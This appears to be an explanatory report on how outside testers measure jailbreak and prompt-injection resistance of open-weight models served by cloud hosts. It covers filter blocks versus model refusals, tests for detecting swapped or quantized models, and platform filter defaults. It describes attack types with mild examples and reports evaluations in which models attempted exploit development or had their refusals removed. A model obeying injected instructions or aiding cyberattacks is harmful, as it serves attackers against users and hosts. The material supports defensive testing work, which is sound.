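# Third-party security testing of open-weight AI models on cloud platforms: methods, comparability and reporting

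## Open-weight models on cloud platforms and the people who test them

In third-party security testing of AI models, outsiders deliberately attack a model and count how often the attacks work. The testers are independent of both the developer that trained the model and the company that runs it, and they often have only an ordinary customer account. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece in response to a written prompt. Many businesses now use open-weight models hosted by another company, and a test of such a service measures the combined work of the developer and the host.

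A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Moonshot's Kimi, publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download and run a copy. Anthropic's Claude is a closed-weight model, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. "Open source" is a separate term whose definition is contested. CBS News ties it to public source code, while F5 Labs, the research group of the security company F5, reserves it for models whose makers also publish their training data and methods.

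NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, points out that developers cannot rescind access to published weights or moderate what people do with them. Any safeguards that developers want every copy of the model to have must therefore be built into the weights.

### Three ways to use one

The first way is to run the model on one's own hardware. Renting a machine is similar, because the customer still installs the model and decides what surrounds it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages as privacy, freedom to modify the model, and a version that changes only when the user changes it. The drawback is the price. By the paper's early 2025 estimate, running the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 required at least $256,000 worth of chips, not including servers. A hosted service charged $1.10 per million tokens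 (word fragments) of the same model's output.

Because of that gap, most people let someone else host the model. Some developers sell access to their own published models. Otherwise, customers use a cloud platform or a specialist inference provider, a company that runs other people's models. Microsoft says that on its platform, a developer such as Meta or Mistral sets the licence terms and price, while Microsoft manages the machines and processes the prompts and answers. The hosting business has grown quickly. According to Defense One (2026), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have shifted since 2024 from providing AI to providing tools, space and security for open-weight developers. The article quoted Microsoft's chief executive on a catalogue of over 11,000 open and closed models.

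The *host* is the company that runs the model and answers requests. An *endpoint* is an address at which one host serves one model with given settings. Many endpoints can serve the same weights and still differ in almost everything else.

### The path of one request

A museum, for example, might build a visitor assistant on an open-weight model hosted on a cloud platform. When a visitor asks what time the café closes, the question first reaches a gateway, which checks the museum's access key, applies usage limits and picks a server. Some customers put a broker such as OpenRouter in front of the gateway to choose which of several hosts receives each request.

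The request then passes through the input filter, a classifier or rule separate from the model, if the platform has one switched on. According to Microsoft, a separate service on its platform, Azure AI Content Safety, screens prompts and answers in real time for certain categories of harmful content when the customer has filtering enabled. If the filter flags a request, it is usually blocked before it reaches the model.

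Once the café question passes, the host's software assembles the text that the model will process. This text starts with the system prompt, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as application-specific instructions from the developer or application designer, typically placed before other input. The museum's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only the museum. The software then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model stores nothing between requests, and finally the visitor's question. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of markers, shows where each speaker's words begin and end. The developer trains the model on one such pattern, so a host that gets the pattern wrong gives the model text in a format it wasn't trained on.

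The model itself then computes an answer, or declines if it has learned to refuse that kind of request. An output filter may check the answer and cut it off or replace it before it reaches the user. Finally, the host may log the exchange. Microsoft says it analyses prompts and completions for harmful content and for patterns of use that break its code of conduct, and it lets some large customers apply to modify that monitoring. A security tester's traffic looks much like the misuse such monitoring is meant to catch.

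The layers overlap deliberately. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", in which safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring limit the damage when any one fails. The order of the steps varies between hosts, and an endpoint may have no filters.

An outside tester can send requests and receive the results, which NIST calls query access, but can see little of what happens in between.

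| Stage | What the tester can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Error codes and response times | Which server, and often which version of the model, answered |
| Input filter | A block, where the host reports it as one | The filter's rules and thresholds |
| System prompt and chat template | Any system prompt the tester supplies; the template the developer published | Text the host adds, and the template it really uses |
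| Weights | The finished answer; the published weights, as a download | Whether the host runs those weights unaltered |
| Output filter | An answer that stops short or gives way to a notice | What the model had written |
| Logging | Nothing, unless the host issues a warning or closes the account | What the host keeps and who reads it |

Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide layers on top of a model, such as content filters, and that these "can skew perception of model performance". Testers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model, though not with a closed one, by downloading the weights and running them outside the platform.

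### The vocabulary of attack

Most of the terms come from NIST's glossary. A *jailbreak* is an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may output. For example, a visitor persuades the museum's assistant to write a limerick about football.

*Prompt injection* works because trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream. In the direct form, the untrusted text comes from the user. In the indirect form, it is in something the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. For example, an assistant might end its summary of a leaflet with the word "pineapple" because a line in the leaflet asks any AI reader to do so.

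*Data extraction* covers two attacks that NIST lists separately. One extracts the system prompt or other hidden context, as when the assistant recites its confidential instructions about gift-shop discounts. The other recovers text from the model's training data, such as a scone recipe that the assistant reproduces word for word.

These categories overlap, since one user message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, and testers divide them differently. F5 Labs' main index measures resistance to injection and jailbreaks together. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security start-up Gray Swan uses "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in content that a model processes.

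NIST defines *red teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. For example, three colleagues might spend a day trying to make an assistant give the wrong opening hours. A *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which attempts worked. If the forbidden output is a limerick, a second model might read every reply and mark the ones that contain one. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that the judge marks as having produced the forbidden result, under a stated counting rule. If the judge marks limericks in 12 of 100 attempts, the rate is 12 percent.

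Security in this sense concerns the model's behaviour, specifically whether someone who controls only the text it reads can make it produce what its developer or host meant it to withhold, follow a stranger's instructions, or give away data. Faults in the cloud account or its software, such as a stolen access key or the hidden executable code in model files that F5 Labs warns about, are ordinary computer security problems and need different tests.

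### Who does the testing, and for whom

Security companies publish a large share of the scores buyers see. Mindgard, which helps organisations defend their AI systems, has reported on a jailbreak of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, and F5 Labs updates two leaderboards every month. These companies have something to sell. F5 Labs' article on open-weight models, for example, ends with an invitation to request a demonstration of F5's own red-teaming product. A commercial motive is a reason to want the method in writing, though it doesn't make a measurement wrong. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own open model did worst on the prompt-injection test in Gray Swan's tracker, so Gray Swan evidently didn't favour its partner there.

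Non-profit laboratories do similar work with a narrower focus on serious harms. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, sent 1,500 attacks to each of four leading closed models for the ranking it announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The British organisation Tech Against Terrorism rated more than 130 models, open and closed, on hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. The organisation's scores, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, record whether a model supplies the requested material but not whether anyone could use it, and most attack success rates have the same limit.

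Governments also run tests, through national AI safety institutes and sometimes through auditors. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms.

Benchmark publishers, many of them academics, supply the questions and scoring rules and leave others to run the tests. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides 6,675 labelled requests for malicious code or harmful security knowledge. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains 375 office tasks that test whether an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, does something that company records do not permit. A researcher can run such a benchmark on any endpoint, so the benchmark's name alone does not identify who ran a test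 or which service they tested.

All of these testers serve, among others, buyers who need to know whether a particular model on a particular platform is safe enough to use. Buyers cannot rely on a common norm for safety practice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found significant disparities in that practice between developers and between jurisdictions. In F5 Labs' view, how a model is hosted is not a proxy for its security, and each model needs its own evaluation. The level of safety a buyer needs also depends on the model's use. A museum, for example, can tolerate failures that a bank can't.

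Buyers also differ in what they need measured. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, gives the view of a buyer who will host an open-weight model alone and wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in", meaning that training has already made its behaviour acceptable. That buyer needs a measurement of the weights, whereas the museum needs a measurement of the weights and the platform working together.

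### Where a "no" comes from

When a forbidden request doesn't produce what it asked for, testers record a "no", which can come from either the model or the system around it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates "system-level refusal", in which the system blocks the request and returns an error or no output, from "model-level refusal", in which the model generates text declining the request. In this report, a *refusal* comes from the model and a *block* comes from a platform filter.

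Young and Moody came across the distinction by accident. They were using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to help label their prompts, and reached it through the broker OpenRouter and the host OpenInference. For 123 of the 6,675 prompts, they received an HTTP 403 error, the web's standard code for "forbidden". The same prompts failed every time, while harmless requests with the same key went through. They concluded that a content policy at the provider was responsible. This inference looks sound, because the pattern rules out a passing technical fault and a model's own refusal would ordinarily arrive as text, not an error code. It is harder to establish from outside whether OpenRouter or OpenInference applied the policy.

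A filter's block is easiest to recognize when it returns an error code. In the experiments behind *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, blocks by closed-model services were mostly empty replies. A filter can also return a stock apology, which looks just like a refusal from the model.

Even researchers who recognise that a filter blocked a request often count the block in the model's score. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses the label REFUSE for a request that Microsoft's Azure filter stopped before generation, but flags the block in its data as the provider's. *Harm or Humor* counts a blocked item as one the model classified as harmful. Zhao and Lin count a provider's block as a safe stop unless the harm has already happened. Each rule has a reason, and *Harm or Humor* explains that dropping blocked items would have inflated the models' results.

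A filter's operator can separate blocks from refusals exactly, even after the test is over. A block replaces the model's answer with a stock notice, so no reply can be both, and the operator knows the notice's wording. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately for filters they had themselves placed in front of models. Of all the refusals credited to the filter, the share it actually produced ranged from 0 to 99 percent across settings that would look identical in a results table. Someone testing a service from outside doesn't know the notice's wording, and Zhang and colleagues treat telling the two apart from outside as a separate research problem.

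Suppose two services each let 10 of 100 attacks through. On the first, the filter blocks 5 and the model refuses 85. On the second, the filter blocks 80 and the model refuses 10. A buyer who stays on the platform has little reason to prefer one to the other. But a buyer who later downloads the weights, or moves to a host without filters, loses the filter and keeps only the model. The first model was seen to refuse 85 attacks. The second was seen to refuse only 10, and its response to the 80 attacks the filter blocked is unknown.

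## What was tested: weights, endpoint or application

A tester can test a model's published weights, one endpoint, or a finished application built on an endpoint. Buyers need different tests depending on whether they plan to stay on a platform or leave it. Published results often give only the model's name, which could mean any of the three.

To test the weights, the tester downloads them and runs them on machines they control, with no platform filter. The result describes the model's own refusals and applies to anyone who runs the same files with similar settings. It doesn't cover anything a hosted service adds, or modified copies of the model, which anyone can make.

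To test an endpoint, the tester sends requests to one host's address and records the responses. The result describes the whole service at that address, on those dates and with those settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines a hosted service by eight elements: model version, provider, protocol, context policy (how much text the model can take in), price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Its main finding is that "model name is not a sufficient operational unit". For security work, the definition also needs to include the platform filter and any system prompt the host adds, since both can change what the service refuses.

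If an endpoint returns a forbidden answer, the model wrote it, so the same weights with similar settings would probably produce it on another host unless a filter blocked it. A refusal is weaker evidence about other hosts, because it may have come from a filter or system prompt that they lack. *RefusalBench* (2026), which put biological research prompts to 18 leading models, attributes the pattern it found to the access path (the route by which the tester reached each model), not to the weights.

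An application adds the customer's own system prompt, documents, tools and checks to an endpoint. A test of the museum's assistant can show whether an instruction hidden in a leaflet makes the assistant e-mail the visitor list to a stranger. If the assistant has no e-mail tool, the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction. That result applies only to the application as tested, so the museum would need to test again after adding a tool or changing the system prompt.

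### How two hosts of one model come to differ

The most discussed difference is numerical precision. Developers often publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, and a host can save memory and money by rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. Cai, Shi and colleagues warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that it might inadvertently affect a model's safety. A request that the original model only narrowly refuses seems the most likely to be answered after rounding. But the developer's own service may also use a rounded copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) because Z.ai itself appeared to serve one.

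Hosts may also use different chat templates for the same question, and many add their own system prompts. Even a few lines of surrounding text can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a short answer format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems.

Sampling settings can also affect test results. The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and *top-p* restricts the choice to the more probable ones. Moonshot AI traced many reports of odd benchmark scores to hosts and users who had set these values wrongly. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the company's first remedy. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The service also checks that the customer's software sends the earlier reasoning back with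 each new turn. If that reasoning is missing and the host doesn't check for it, the model continues from a different conversation.

Chance affects refusals too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts under different random seeds and temperatures on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 6.7 to 12.0 percent of the prompts were highly unstable, with the model refusing in some runs but not in others. Two hosts running identical weights at different default temperatures could therefore produce somewhat different refusal rates.

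For agents, the handling of tool calls matters as much. A tool call is structured model output that requests an action, such as sending an e-mail, and the host's software has to recognise it and pass it on. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* published counts from one set of requests in November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks, about 13 percent fewer, though every call on both was correctly formed. A commenter in the forum thread *Kimi vendor verifier* claimed that Amazon's model-hosting platform, Bedrock, silently lost 20 to 30 percent of Kimi's attempted calls, but offered no data. Such a fault would distort a prompt-injection test, because the judge would record a failed attack when the hijacked agent had tried to send the e-mail but the host had dropped the call.

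Hosts also give customers different options. In a March 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues, Amazon Bedrock offered full control of the sampling settings but no log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model. Google's Vertex AI offered both, with log probabilities for the top five tokens. DeepSeek's own service provided them for the top 20 tokens but allowed only partial control of the sampling settings. A tester therefore can't always send the same request to two hosts.

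A host can install new software or switch to a copy of the model with rounded weights without notice, while the endpoint keeps the same name and address. Each test result should therefore include the date of the test.

### Checking an endpoint against the published weights

A tester has to compare whole collections of answers and judge whether they could have come from the same source, because exact comparison doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with random token selection turned off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because different chips and software perform the arithmetic slightly differently.

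In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned that idea into a two-sample test, a standard statistical procedure. The basic version has five steps.

1. The tester picks a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester runs the published weights and collects a reference sample, about ten answers per prompt. The endpoint then supplies a second sample of the same size, at the same temperature and maximum length.
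3. The tester scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The score is called a kernel, written *k*.
4. Three averages go into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They are the similarity of reference answers to each other, of endpoint answers to each other, and of reference answers to endpoint answers:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

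   Here *p* and *p′* are two reference answers to one prompt, and *q* and *q′* are two endpoint answers to it.

5. The tester works out how large the number could get by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" at random, and recompute the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the endpoint's answers come from a different distribution.

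Suppose pairs of reference answers match at 24 percent of positions on average, pairs of endpoint answers at 30 percent, and pairs with one answer from each source at 20 percent. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.14. If both samples came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

In trials with known changes, such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it caught the typical change about three times in four. It also usually detected a model that had been briefly trained further on computer code, although the test prompts were Wikipedia text. This suggests that security testers can use harmless prompts to detect that a host has retrained a model.

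Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with the weights at two accepted precisions and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. All the endpoints of Microsoft Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results don't show how those hosts behave today.

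A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether the endpoint is less safe. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a deviation and the change in scores on a coding benchmark, and they didn't measure refusals. A security tester can run the same procedure on prompts closer to the intended attacks, but any filter that stops some of the answers will then also register as a difference.

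Moonshot takes a simpler approach with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released as open source alongside Kimi K2.6. The tool runs six checks on a host and compares the scores with those of Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the first check sends request settings that the model isn't meant to run with, such as a wrong temperature, and a compliant host must reject them. Two checks test image handling. Another uses competition mathematics problems to force very long answers, which expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short answers don't. The last two test tool calls and a full programming task. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

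Moonshot says it built the tool after comparing other hosts with its own service and finding "widespread" differences. The company competes with those hosts for customers, but it published most of the checks, so a host can rerun them to dispute a bad score. None of the six checks measures refusals or resistance to attack. A host could add a system prompt that makes the model more compliant and still pass them all, so a pass mainly rules out faults that would spoil a security test, such as lost tool calls.

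### What the checks miss

Light quantization is hard to detect from a model's text output. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed close to 50 percent, the level expected by chance. On smaller models, the MMD test detected such a substitution less than a fifth of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a different statistic. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the endpoint and about 100 from a local copy, then ranks them by the probability the local model assigns them. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. This test also did not reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models. However, it reliably detected when a host had secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, a change that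 matters more for security, for both models and all three prompts in the experiment.

A host can also answer some requests with the original model and others with a rounded copy. Cai and colleagues found that when only one in five answers came from the rounded copy, the MMD test did no better than chance at detecting it. If requests were assigned at random, the copy would affect a jailbreak test's results only in proportion to its share of the answers, but a host could also choose which requests the copy answers.

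Model substitution is harder to detect when the host recognises the test. Cai and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a provider compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks, sends the matches to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. They don't report catching a host doing this. Any check that uses public questions is vulnerable, including most of Moonshot's. Mixing new prompts into ordinary traffic from an ordinary account makes the test harder to recognise, but a host could still treat suspicious requests, such as a security tester's, differently.

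Checks that use more than text are stronger but need the host's help. If the host offers log probabilities, testers can detect much smaller changes than they can from text alone. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of overall distributions from checks in which tester and host share the random seed, which lets the tester work out which token the model should have chosen. Some newer chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced throughput by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. They consider this the most robust solution, but it works only if hosts adopt it.

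Tests can also make the opposite error and report a different model when the model is genuine. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to genuine models, as many hosts do, and ran the usual text tests. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model in 67 percent of cases and the rank-based test in 53 percent. The paper's own method offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks in 20 situations, with 50 attempts at each. A system prompt seldom changes that preference, and false alarms fell to 7 percent. The method also told apart all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment, although these models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

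An added system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can change what the service refuses, so a security tester needs to know about it and the alarm isn't entirely false. It makes sense to compare both the text and the tool choices. If the text differs but the tool choices match, the host is probably serving the right model with something added around it. Wang and colleagues also describe a cruder check. If the host reports more input tokens than the tester sent, it has probably added text.

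Outright substitution still happens, at least among resellers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies that resell access to leading models, in which 45.8 percent of the 24 endpoints examined failed an identity check. In one case, the model advertised as GPT-5 was a small open-weight model. These resellers are very different from the large cloud platforms, so the figure is weak evidence about substitution on those platforms. There is no settled method yet for detecting substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes output-only audits as having limited robustness, and proposes checking the reasoning summaries that some services return.

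### Which object the 2026 evaluations tested

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, between the two releases. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (CTC), says the institutes tested the served version. The assessment doesn't name an endpoint and says only that the specifics of the "hosting setup" led the institutes to run a selective set of tests.

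The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations in a simulated network. This endpoint result probably carries over to the published weights on a host without filters, because any filters around the tested model didn't block those attempts. A host that screens requests for cyberattacks might still stop them, but the assessment contains no evidence either way. The capability scores carry over only if Moonshot published the same model it had been serving, which UK AISI planned to check. In a separate analysis quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the institute said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

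CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July 2026, tested the weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran them on servers it rented, using the developer's recommended settings, rather than going through Z.ai's service or another host's. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. That rules out large errors, but Cai and colleagues found that quantized and full-precision models often score almost the same on benchmarks, so a small shift in refusals could go unnoticed. CAISI warns that tests through a hosted service could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

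GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step with software tools. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but CAISI tested those models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 with no filter. The comparison is fair for someone who will run GLM-5.2 alone, but a buyer on a platform with filters can't use it to judge the size of the gap.

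SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested the same model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. If SaferAI sent its tasks through Z.ai's public API, its finding applies to both the weights and any safeguards Z.ai had added, since neither stopped any of the tasks. The finding doesn't extend to a cloud platform with its own filters. The contrast with CAISI's 30 requests could come from a different mix of tasks rather than the endpoint, because GLM-5.2 refused blunt requests but accepted practical tasks within CAISI's own tests.

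Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is the hardest of these to classify because the CTC article describing its pilot doesn't say whether the testers ran the open-weight models locally or through a host. In the article, Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation, says the pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers to single questions with no jailbreaks. Changing the stated reason for a request from explicit harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. An open-weight model's low score could mean that the model refuses few requests or that a host changed it, and a high score could partly reflect a host's filter. The comparison between stated reasons is more reliable, provided each model was tested on the same endpoint throughout.

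Two of the pilot's models were copies that third parties had modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Tests of the original weights do not predict how such a copy behaves, and a host that offered one under the original name would be serving a very different product.

### When one host refuses and another complies

Suppose a model refuses a request on its developer's service, but a cloud platform that advertises the same model answers it. The tester should first repeat the request many times on both, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance. If the difference persists, the most useful next step is to run the published weights locally with the developer's recommended settings. If the local copy refuses, the cloud platform has probably changed something. If the local copy answers, the refusal probably comes from something the developer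 adds to its service.

| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Over many repetitions, both hosts refuse about equally often |
| Filter on the developer's service | The local copy complies, and the developer's service returns an error code or the same notice every time |
| System prompt on the developer's service | The local copy starts refusing when the tester adds a similar prompt, and the service reports more input tokens than the tester sent |
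| System prompt on the cloud platform | The platform reports too many input tokens, and its text differs from the reference while its tool choices match |
| Lower precision on the cloud platform | The local copy refuses at 16 bits but complies when the tester rounds it to 8 or 4 |
| Different template, temperature or reasoning mode | The local copy complies when the tester copies the platform's settings |
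| Retrained or substituted model on the cloud platform | Answers to harmless prompts differ from the reference even with matched settings, and tool choices may differ too |
| Recent update on either host | New answers differ from those the tester saved from the same endpoint earlier |

The size of the difference can also help identify its cause. Quantization would most plausibly change the answers to borderline requests. If the model refuses almost nothing on one platform, that platform may be serving a copy with the refusals removed. Several causes can act together, so the tester should change one setting at a time.

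When a model is too large for most testers to run, they can compare several hosts instead, as Gao and colleagues did for the largest Llama model. A host whose answers differ from all the others is suspect. Agreement among hosts is weaker evidence than a match with the output of the original weights, since the hosts may all have rounded the weights in the same way.

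## The filters that cloud platforms add

The same open-weight model may be filtered on one cloud platform and unfiltered on another. Microsoft turns filters on by default, Amazon leaves most of them for the customer to attach, and Google's most direct filter integration covers only its own Gemini models. This difference matters most for copies retrained to remove refusals. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning (further training) removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist.

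### What runs by default

Foundry, Microsoft's hosting platform, applies different rules depending on how the customer obtains the model. Microsoft itself licenses some models to customers, including certain Llama models, under the label "Models sold by Azure". It gives each of these a default guardrail, a named set of rules that specify a risk, where to look for it, and what to do on finding it.

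As of May 2026, Microsoft's default filters for text models check both prompts and answers for four categories of harm (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm). Another detector checks prompts for jailbreaks, and two more check answers for protected text and code. None of the four harm categories covers malicious code or cyberattacks, so a plainly worded request for malicious code might well pass. The defaults also don't include a detector for indirect prompt injection, though customers can add one. For two Llama 3.2 models that accept images, the filters check only the text.

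Any customer can change the thresholds, but turning a filter off requires approval. Microsoft considers requests only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. In December 2025, Microsoft wrote that becoming a managed customer was not currently possible. An independent tester with an ordinary account will therefore usually have to test these models with the filters on.

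The rules are looser for serverless deployments, in which Microsoft runs a model from its catalogue and the customer pays per token. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, describes a default filter that the customer can switch off for individual endpoints. The filter also doesn't run if the customer's software uses an API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. Two testers could therefore send the same prompts to the same deployment with the filter running for only one of them.

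Customers can also install the weights on dedicated virtual machines that they manage. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes real-time screening for serverless deployments, not for these machines.

Agents need to be checked separately from models, because if a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent built in Foundry's agent service, it completely replaces the model's own. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail has no violence check for tool calls, so Foundry doesn't scan those calls for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that check. A test of the museum's model endpoint could therefore overstate how well the museum's agent is protected.

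Customers have to set up the main filters on Amazon Bedrock themselves, and can call a model without them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells these filters as Bedrock Guardrails, a set of configurable policies that include content filters, forbidden topics, word lists and filters for sensitive information. The security company Elastic wrote a rule to detect calls made without guardrails, published on detection.fyi as *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*. Bedrock also automatically checks images for apparent child sexual abuse material and may block the request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

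Google's filter service is Model Armor. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, lists five types of risk that the service screens for: hate speech and other harmful content, child sexual abuse material, prompt injection and jailbreaks, malicious links, and sensitive data. Customers configure Model Armor through templates or through floor settings, which are minimum rules for a whole project.

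Google Cloud also offers open models as a managed service, but Model Armor's direct connection to that service covers only Gemini. To screen an open model, the customer must route its traffic through another product. Google Cloud lists Apigee, its API gateway, as working with all models on all clouds. Google Kubernetes Engine, its service for running software on groups of machines, works with models that use OpenAI's request format.

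Google Cloud also mentions "non-configurable filters" on "our deployed models". It is unclear whether that phrase includes other developers' open models, so a tester would have to ask Google or compare the endpoint with a local copy of the model.

These settings change, so the table gives the date when each page matched the description. The AWS page is from the documentation for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS warns that features may vary by region.

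| Service | On by default | Customer must switch on | Who can adjust or turn off | Monitoring regardless | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Check for child sexual abuse images | Bedrock Guardrails | The customer configures its own Guardrails | Automated abuse detection, at AWS's discretion | AWS, 4 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Azure | Four harm categories at medium; jailbreak and protected-material detectors | Indirect-injection detector and other extras | Any customer can change thresholds; only approved customers can turn filters off | Automated review, with human review unless Microsoft agrees otherwise | Microsoft, 16 May 2026 (defaults); Microsoft, 11 June 2026 (permissions); Microsoft, 3 October 2025 (monitoring) |
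| Microsoft Foundry, serverless deployments in the older portal | Four harm categories at medium, through one API only | Separate filtering for any other API | The customer, for each endpoint | Unclear | Microsoft, 12 June 2026 |
| Google Cloud, managed open models | Unclear whether Google's built-in filters apply | Model Armor, through another product | The customer sets Model Armor's thresholds | Unclear | Google Cloud, 4 December 2025 (open models); Google Cloud, 2 April 2026 (Model Armor); Google Cloud, 4 June 2026 (built-in filters) |

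Abuse monitoring, unlike filtering, can lead to action against the customer's account. When algorithms detect possible abuse of a model sold by Azure, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and employees review it when necessary. Customers with modified monitoring are exempt from human review and the related storage, but automated review may continue.

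On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models. That exemption may matter to a testing firm that wants to keep its attacks private. The rules can change within months. In June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as automated, with no human review. By November, it allowed its staff to review flagged traffic for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

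### What a block looks like to the caller

Blocks reach the tester's software in several forms, and a script written only to collect answers will mishandle most of them.

When Bedrock blocks an image as apparent child sexual abuse material, the caller receives HTTP error 400 with the label "ValidationException". Error 400 is the general code for a bad request, so a script may treat the block as a formatting error and record the item as missing. The 403 errors that Young and Moody received could have disappeared from their data in the same way.

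Some platforms return a structured notice instead of an answer. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI와 Model Armor의 통합*, the Korean edition of a guide to using Model Armor with Gemini, includes a sample response that gives "MODEL_ARMOR" as the reason for the block. The response also lists the filters involved, including the one for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the model's version, but contains no text from the model. A script that looks only for answer text might stop with an error or save an empty string. A judge would probably mark the empty string as a failed attack, and the model would appear to have resisted a prompt it may never have received.

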